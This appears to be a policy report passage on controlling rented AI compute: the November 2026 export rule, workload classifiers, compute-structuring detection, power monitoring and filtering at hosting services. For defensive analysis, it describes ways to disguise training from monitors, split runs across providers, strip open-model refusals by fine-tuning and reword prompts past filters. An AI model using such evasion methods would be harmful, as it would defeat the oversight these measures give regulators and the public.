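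The case of Megaspeed is less clear. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it a Chinese company, cites reports of deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and adds that some of the chips may have been sent to China. If they were, that was smuggling, which is a different offence from renting and needs a different safeguard.

The evidence on Kimi K3 is indirect. Reuters reported that Moonshot relies on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them, and the analysis cannot show which they did.

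ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Its April estimate for all AI compute was more than a third. The lower figure comes from a new model of China's chip supply, and the size of the change shows how uncertain such estimates are.

### Who needs a licence under the November rule

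American export law still applies to a controlled chip after its first sale, so it can bind a data centre in Malaysia. Anyone who re-exports the chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies that principle to rental. Companies need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to a significant volume of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The text covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the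 customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, although Johnson's news report describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

The licence requirement therefore depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on the model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the trigger "turns on the end customer". The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, which did apply to models.

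BIS also looks beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre can need a licence even if its customer is from an unrestricted country, when that customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 2,000 advanced chips in Osaka to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The developer is not a restricted company, but under the rule the compute counts as going "to or for" one.

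How the compute is used matters only under the exception for "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. BIS does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. The exception applies only if the data centre provides the compute solely for such systems, the exporter reports the arrangement, and the systems do not generate new content.

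The owner or operator of a data centre that already has the chips must also get a licence if it begins to rent a significant volume of compute to a restricted company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, and the duty applies even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could therefore still rent a cluster in Virginia, but expects BIS to address this.

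A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight describes an additional licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries.

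### How much compute the limit allows

The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", which is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips concerned. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

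BIS does not translate the limit into numbers of chips, but National Law Review does in its article on the "new toaster".

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | 223 |

Some reports put the limit at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips and others at about 760 because the first figure is for B200s and the second is for H100s. Counted as B200s, INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips are about seven times the limit.

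To see how the limit compares with a frontier training run, take 330 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for a year (31.5 million seconds):

330 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a twenty-fourth of 10^26 FLOP. However, the calculation combines the number of B200s with the speed of an H100, so it comes out too low. The rule's own figure avoids the problem. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second for the whole group of chips, whichever type they are:

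7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Finishing it in 100 days would take nearly 40 times the limit, or about 29,000 H100s. These chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer training at that precision could get about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is close to the estimated total for the largest Chinese model released by October 2026.

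The limit is therefore far below what frontier training needs, and less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence. A low limit makes it harder for a company to train a large model by staying just under it or by splitting the job among unconnected providers. The rule counts "linked data centres", which share their work over a network, as one.

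However, the limit is generous for running a finished model. BIS says it wants to control compute for running advanced models as well as for training them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 2.8 terabytes if each takes one byte. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so 334 of them could hold roughly 20 copies of the weights, or somewhat fewer allowing for the extra memory each copy needs to run. A restricted company could run all of these copies abroad without putting its provider over the limit.

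TPP also measures speed, and the rule has no running total like the one in step 4. A customer could therefore rent 700 H100s for ten years without exceeding the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for an afternoon.

### What suppliers and data centres must check

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The November rule adds a way for a supplier to show that it lacked such knowledge. To do so, according to National Law Review, a company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must obtain the records of the data centre's customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS added this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

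If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that does not know who its customers are may therefore find it hard to buy chips. The supplier must also tell the data centre that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's authorisation.

This covers the first two of the seven steps well and the third in part, since the supplier must ask about remote access and training on behalf of others. Otherwise it differs from a bank's system. The data centre doesn't regularly report suspicious customers to the government. BIS decides licence applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule states no factors for the decision.

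### When the rule takes effect

Reports gave different dates for the rule because it has several. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 and released the text the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

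The deadline of 17 February 2027, 90 days later, applies only to data centres that were already renting a significant volume of compute to restricted companies and want to continue. Those without a licence by then may "face future export restrictions". Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says that all the requirements begin after 90 days, and Johnson says that the period is for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The rule's text supports neither account. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing services count.

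### Shell companies and hidden owners

The most common doubt about customer identification is that a determined customer will have someone else sign the contract. A Chinese laboratory could set up a company in Singapore with local directors, or buy time from a reseller that has already passed the checks. The November rule was written to address this. It traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, takes account of control as well as ownership, and covers compute that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary.

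How well this works depends on what the provider can find out. An honest subsidiary will name its parent, but a front company will produce documents that name someone else. The chip supplier sees only what the data centre passes on. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that existing contracts may not entitle operators to information about their customers' customers. Usage records can help, because a newly formed company with no products and few employees has little reason to rent thousands of chips for months. But a front company that rents 20 chips looks like any other start-up, so usage records help only with large rentals.

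The presumption of knowledge is the rule's most useful measure against shell companies because data centres no longer benefit from not asking about their customers. The presumption does not help when a data centre asks and is told a convincing lie.

### Uneven enforcement

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that many countries would need to adopt their scheme, because AI companies could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The November rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to the chips wherever they are. A provider in Europe will need a licence to serve Moonshot above the limit, just as one in Malaysia would. BIS also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements. None of this applies to Chinese chips made without controlled American technology.

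The Commerce Department may not enforce the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. ChinaTalk strongly supports the rule and expects it to constrain Chinese laboratories considerably, but says it is unclear whether the department will use it. ChinaTalk also reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. If BIS approved most of them, the rule would produce useful records of who rents what but would block access to very little computing power.

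### The cost to small providers

The checks are proportionally more expensive for a small data centre than for Amazon or Microsoft, which already have large compliance departments. Heim and colleagues expected little burden on the market because they had very large customers in mind. The November limit is much lower. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, renting 758 of them for a year would cost about $13 million, near the bottom of the range that concerned Heim and colleagues.

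A small operator with no Chinese customers needs no licence under the data-centre control, but it may still have to prove to its chip supplier that it has none. Much of this work arguably consists of organising information that providers already collect for billing, and an operator can do it once and reuse the records. However, tracing ownership is new work for many providers, and a small firm might turn away customers with complicated ownership. The seven-step scheme could reduce this work by applying full checks only above a certain number of chip-hours, but such a threshold would miss small-scale misuse.

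### Disputed legal authority

BIS may also lack the legal power to impose the whole rule. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider sends its customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access.

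BIS now relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It presents the rule as a control on where chips go and how people use them, and calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument looks stronger for new sales, where the supplier ships a physical chip and knows who will use it, than for installed chips, where only the people logging in change. WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break if it continued to operate without the licence it is supposed to get within 90 days.

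The sharpest dispute is over earlier deals. BIS says that its 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" in China always covered chips for which a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls the position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier deals as "contestable". These firms advise the affected companies and have reason to stress the doubts, but BIS itself issued the 2009 opinion.

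Nvidia seems to have prepared for the stricter reading. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could meet that condition and still need a licence under the new control. If Chinese customers used 49% of the compute in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, they would be using 4,900 chips, more than six times the limit.

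## Recognising what a computing job is for

Workload classification uses power, network and usage records to infer what kind of job a group of chips is doing. Customer identification relies largely on what customers say about their plans, and workload classification lets a provider check those statements. If a customer claims to be forecasting the weather but its chips show the power and network patterns of language model training, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

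### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's technical records by how closely they describe a job.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip, number of chips and hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
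| How busy the processor cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Chip-hours set an upper limit on the compute any one job could have used. The network layout is another clue, because a customer who wants thousands of accelerators joined by very fast links is probably planning to train a large model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little to or from the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users.

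Training also uses more energy than inference. Both run data forward through the network, but training then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text. A customer can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

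### How a classifier produces a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works in five steps:

1. Software reads nine counters on each chip once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the cores are.
2. A program cuts the readings into windows of, for example, 30 seconds.
3. For each window, the program calculates summary figures, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether the pattern repeats at regular intervals.
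4. These figures go into a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests derived from labelled examples, and their combined results give a probability that the chip is training a model.
5. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the probability at which it raises an alert. A regulator looking for secret training would set this low and accept more false alarms, while a provider that did not want to accuse its customers would set it high.

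Heim and colleagues suggest that providers compare a classifier's label for each job with what the customer declared, and investigate when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

### What the 95% figure measured

Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% in identifying AI training, but the experiments behind that figure tested how well software could tell which neural network a job was training. They used data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, all of which trained neural networks. The networks came from ten families in 26 variants, mostly for recognising images or processing language, and had to be identified from seven readings, including the chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*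 (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports that summarising each whole recording, instead of using a short extract, raised accuracy to just over 95%, about five points better than earlier methods.

The data contained no weather forecasts and no chatbots, so the result does not show how well a provider could tell training from other work, let alone dangerous training from harmless training. Nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer types of hardware than a commercial cloud would have.

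The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues seem to have split these recordings at random between training and testing, so the classifier could have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on another's from the same job.

### Tests against operators who hide their work

In 2026 researchers began to test whether a classifier can recognise training when someone is disguising it, which is the question that matters for regulation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. The runs included ordinary training, inference, and other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

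The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. They tested each of the 20 kinds of disguise on a classifier trained on the other 19. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which ran on a single chip and whose designers knew how the previous version of the classifier worked. The result for several chips is encouraging for anyone looking for large runs, which need many chips, but the largest machine in the tests had only eight.

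The result also depends on accurate counter readings. A cloud customer normally can't alter the counters, but a company that owns the machine could feed the monitor false readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the counters by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

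The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learns what the operator's declared work looks like on a given chip, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. It therefore needs no examples of disguised training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, and in a day-long test it caught all 188 episodes of training slipped in among inference, typically within three seconds.

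Kimpson also showed how the method can fail. If the inspectors forget to record some kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make their reference recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. All of his tests used one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters.

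### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when it is looking for something rare. Suppose a group of providers runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 of them are of concern. Suppose also the classifier has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of the jobs of concern) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of the others unflagged).

- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
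- False alerts: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

Only 19 of the 518 alerts, or fewer than 4%, would be correct. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, there would still be about 305 false alerts for every 20 correct ones. Their rates are for 30-second windows, so the rates for whole jobs would depend on how the provider combined the results. For half of the alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 500.

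Whether this matters depends on what follows an alert. Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high if each alert means reporting a customer to a regulator. But 518 alerts a year is about ten a week, few enough for a group of large providers to follow up each one with a phone call.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem of false alarms worse. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each raised false alarms that often, the verifier would get more than 1,100 an hour. It would have to ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips raised them together.

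### Dividing a run to stay below a threshold

Compute structuring means dividing a training run so that each part stays below a threshold. The name comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into small ones to avoid an automatic report. A developer could run the parts one after another, passing partly trained weights from one provider to the next, or run them at the same time in several data centres that regularly exchange updates.

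Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, presented at the AAAI conference, propose a way to catch both. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- These providers can record the compute, network traffic and similar figures for each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.
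- A developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The method first sorts jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. Seferis and Fist suggest that if the law requires reports at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for total operations should be set at 10^24 to catch training runs split into smaller jobs.

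The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. An inspector looks into any customer whose combined total or combined speed is too high. The speed limit should be low enough that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. For a model of 10^26 FLOP, that is

10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 10^18 operations a second,

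or about 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. A developer gains nothing by dividing a run into successive parts, because the combined speed stays the same.

Seferis and Fist argue case by case, without experiments, that the method would catch every form of structuring they list, unless the parts could train almost independently. For disguised jobs, they argue that a developer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that the run needs. This is a good argument for thresholds as long as frontier training needs all three.

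The method's assumptions about providers are weaker. A developer could split a run among many small data centres, none capable of frontier training on its own, so every provider that could host a part would have to report, not just the largest ten. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so a laboratory could evade it by renting through front companies if nobody noticed the connection.

More efficient training could also undermine the method. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and the lower thresholds would catch more ordinary customers.

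The more serious trend is training that needs little communication. In standard training, groups of chips exchange updates after every step, so they have to be close together. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, although with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. Suppose two data centres trained a model the size of Kimi K3 this way, storing each parameter in one byte. If a step took ten seconds and they exchanged the weights every 500 steps, they would send 2.8 terabytes about every 83 minutes, an average of 4.5 gigabits a second. An ordinary commercial link can carry that, but either provider could spot such a large, regular flow.

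*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these techniques make parallel structuring much more feasible, and that it will be difficult to detect unless providers share information. It also finds that work on customer identification and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to deal with the risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory or size of clusters that escape monitoring, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though it expects that competent adversaries could evade the internet providers' checks. Nobody has yet shown that the techniques work at the frontier. A very large run is still hard to divide without leaving traces, but a regulator would be unwise to count on that lasting many years.

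### Watching the data centre from outside

A company that owns its data centre has no cloud provider monitoring it, so a regulator that did not trust the company's reports would need measurements the company could not falsify. A power meter on the cable into the building is one way to get them.

During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) track it using a sonar method that estimates the most likely path of a changing frequency. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

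They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, training disguised this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

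These figures come from a simulated data centre, not a real one. The meter detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. The simulated data centre gave 90% of its peak power to one main job and ran several small training jobs in the background whether or not the main job was training. The method is therefore suited to finding a data centre devoted mainly to one large training run, and would not find a small fine-tuning job among thousands of inference servers.

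Satellites or aircraft could find an undeclared data centre by its heat, using infrared imaging, which Ansari mentions. But heat shows only that a building uses a lot of power, and this method does not help with small facilities. Training the open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, which is an average of only 150 kilowatts.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network-monitoring device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. This is meant to prevent a company from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared job. The device would record a hash of all the data that passed through the cable, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later demand some of the data, check it against the hash and have a secure facility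 examine it. No one has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

All of these sensors except the infrared camera require access to the site, so foreign inspectors could install them only with the host country's consent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify an agreement on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

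### Type of computation and intent

Usage records show how much computation took place and of what type, but not what it was for. The fourth premise of the argument for neutral safeguards was that infrastructure companies can tell dangerous use from ordinary use. For most misuse, these records do not support that premise.

Suppose a security company and a criminal group each rent 16 chips to run Kimi K3. The company asks the model to find weaknesses in a client's software, and the criminals ask it to find weaknesses in a hospital's. Both jobs load the same weights and do the same kind of arithmetic, so they draw about the same power. They differ in their prompts and in whether the software's owner gave permission, so a better classifier would not help.

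Fine-tuning has the same problem. A law firm that adapts a model to legal documents and a fraudster who removes its refusals both run a short training job, usually far below any threshold. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method does not address people who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but they treat this mainly as a concern for future models. They wrote before K3's release, which brought open weights close to the frontier.

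Usage records can reveal violations of rules about the computation itself. If the law requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an unreported run above that threshold is a violation whatever the developer's motives. Records could also help enforce the limits of the exception for recommender systems in the American rule of November 2026, by showing whether chips reserved for ranking products were training something else. The MIT experiments suggest that records can sometimes reveal the kind of network, but their data included no recommender systems.

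### Whether usage records reveal too much

Customers may object that this monitoring would expose their business secrets or their users' private data. The usual reply is that metadata, meaning records about a job rather than its contents, is enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses only physical measurements such as power and temperature, not the weights, training data or code. Seferis and Fist add that providers could identify customers to a regulator by code number instead of name.

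Metadata can reveal sensitive information, although the reply is right about what the classifiers need. Weiss and colleagues' classifier inferred which network a customer was training from such readings alone, and a competitor might pay for that information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Attackers have also reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active.

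Providers can reduce the risk by taking readings less often. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256. A meter for a whole building needs only two readings a second. Providers could also delete the raw readings once they have labelled the job, although an investigator might later want them.

Less detailed records still show the type and amount of computation. But somebody would have to read the prompts to find out whether a customer was preparing a fraud, and the privacy objection would then apply in full.

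## Screening models and their use at hosting services

A hosting service can read its customers' prompts if it runs the models for them, but not if it is a repository, which only distributes model files for people to run elsewhere.

A government could require hosting services to refuse the files of models that fail a safety test, filter the prompts and answers of every model they run, and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. Each requirement would affect many Chinese models, because foreign companies already host them on a large scale. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 services based outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock, that run DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, according to Just Security.

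### Refusing models that fail a safety test

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, outlines a certification scheme for hosted models in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (2026). With a register added to link each certificate to a file, it would have five steps:

1. A technical standards body sets tests and pass marks for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control.
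2. An authorised auditor tests a model. If the model passes, the auditor enters the file's hash in a public register.
3. When someone uploads a model, the hosting service calculates the file's hash and looks for it in the register.
4. The service publishes the model if it finds a valid certificate, and otherwise refuses it.
5. If later tests reveal a flaw, the auditor withdraws the certificate and the service removes the file.

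The hosting service needs to see only the file, so the scheme does not intrude on users' privacy. The scheme can also treat American and Chinese open-weight models alike, because auditors can download the weights and test them without the developer's help. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to the joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 as proof that governments can publish results within days. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular government testing. But speed also depends on politics. The article's author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

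A model can pass a safety test because it refuses dangerous requests or because it lacks dangerous abilities, but people who have the model file can remove the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A certificate for a downloadable model should therefore depend on what the model can do after testers have tried to remove its safeguards. Refusal scores are more useful for a model that a hosting service runs itself, because customers who can only send prompts cannot change the weights.

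MacCarthy answers this objection in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He argues that fine-tuning can also remove the safety features of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave them out of the review. That is true, but the developer of a closed model runs the fine-tuning service and can inspect the training examples or close the account. No one can do this when a stranger fine-tunes downloaded weights. MacCarthy himself describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

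Certification also creates a lot of work. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop held with the code-sharing site GitHub, warns that review before upload is difficult for software that developers revise constantly. Such review might also turn a hosting service from a neutral platform into a publisher, with a publisher's responsibilities. Limiting certification to the most capable models would remove most of this burden. Amodei notes in his July post on Anthropic's website that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

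### Filtering prompts and answers

A hosting service can first send each prompt to a classifier, a smaller model that estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the score is low enough, the service passes the prompt to the main model. It then checks the answer in the same way, because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful reply. Depending on the scores, it delivers the answer, blocks it or refers it to staff. A service can use an existing classifier instead of building its own. Partnership on AI mentions Llama Guard, which Meta has published for anyone to use.

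Filtering is the easiest of the three duties to apply regardless of origin. The classifier reads text and is separate from the main model's weights, so a service can use the same one with Kimi K3 and an American model. It still works if somebody has removed the main model's refusals. It also makes the most difference for models that refuse least, which were the Chinese ones in the US government's 2025 tests.

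A hosting service can filter only text it can read, so filtering does not work with computing methods that hide prompts from the host. It also fails when a customer rents bare chips and installs a model on them, because the compute provider does not process the prompts. Casper and colleagues say external filters are trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights.

Even a good filter is weak against persistence. Suppose it blocks 95% of malicious prompts, and an attacker rewords a blocked request 20 times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would get through is

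1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. Some requests may never get through. But an attacker who keeps trying leaves a long series of blocked requests in the account's history, which the hosting service can look for.

### Watching accounts for patterns of abuse

To monitor accounts, a hosting service records each customer's prompts, blocked requests, volume of use and payment details. Software checks these records for patterns that a single prompt would not reveal, such as repeated rewording of a blocked request, or dozens of new accounts that share a payment card and send similar prompts. An employee reviews the accounts that the software flags. Partnership on AI lists possible responses, from a warning to suspension, termination and a report to the authorities.

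Account monitoring can apply the same rules whichever model a customer uses, because the rules concern the customer's behaviour. It is less private than filtering because the service must keep a history, at least for a while, whereas a filter can discard a prompt once it has scored it.

Monitoring is much weaker at a repository. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement depends on logins, so a repository has more control over the registered users who upload models than over people who download them. It can close the account of someone who uploads a model built for fraud and remove the model from search results, but it usually cannot identify the people who already have copies.

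An attacker can also divide requests among several companies. If the attacker in the example spread 20 attempts over the 16 services that offer DeepSeek's model, each service would see only one or two, which could easily be a misunderstanding. Hosting services could share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud, but some of those accounts would belong to innocent customers. Intermediaries cause a similar problem. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to many models through one service, so the company running a model may see only OpenRouter's account and not the person behind the request.

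### What hosting services do now

The large cloud companies have published little about testing the Chinese models they offer, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. It says that only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have tested one, DeepSeek-R1, and that Amazon and Google have never made such a claim. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess risk and safety. Whether a cloud company tests a model before release does not determine whether it filters the model's prompts.

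Repositories face the more basic problem that a model file can contain malicious software. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found over 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. In July 2025 another company, Pillar Security, disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of file used by 1.5 million models. Hugging Face declined to class this as a security issue, and Fedasiuk infers that it considers checking models to be someone else's job. That may be too broad a conclusion from one decision, but the decision shows that a repository can have its own view of its responsibilities.

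Fedasiuk proposes that the Commerce Department require repositories to document where models come from and scan files for known signs of poisoning. Scanning is cheap and works the same way whatever country a model comes from. It protects people who download a file against a malicious author, but it does not protect the victims of someone who uses a clean model to commit fraud.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models by running the weights itself, so its results do not show how well hosts' filters work. To measure the effect of a host's filter, a tester would send the same malicious requests to the same weights both directly and through the hosting service. The tester would also send ordinary requests, including legitimate ones about computer security, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the malicious ones.

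### Certification and liability in American policy

In 2026, several authors proposed that the United States make hosting conditional on a safety test, but they differed on which models the condition should cover.

| Proposal | What a hosting service could offer | Same rule for US and Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, April | On American clouds, only models with minimum scores on standard safety tests | Yes |
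| MacCarthy, July | Foreign open-weight models only if certified | Tests yes, hosting duty no |
| Just Security, *Regulate, Don’t Ban* | Only models that have passed safety tests | Yes |
| MacCarthy, August | Only models that comply with American safety rules | Yes |

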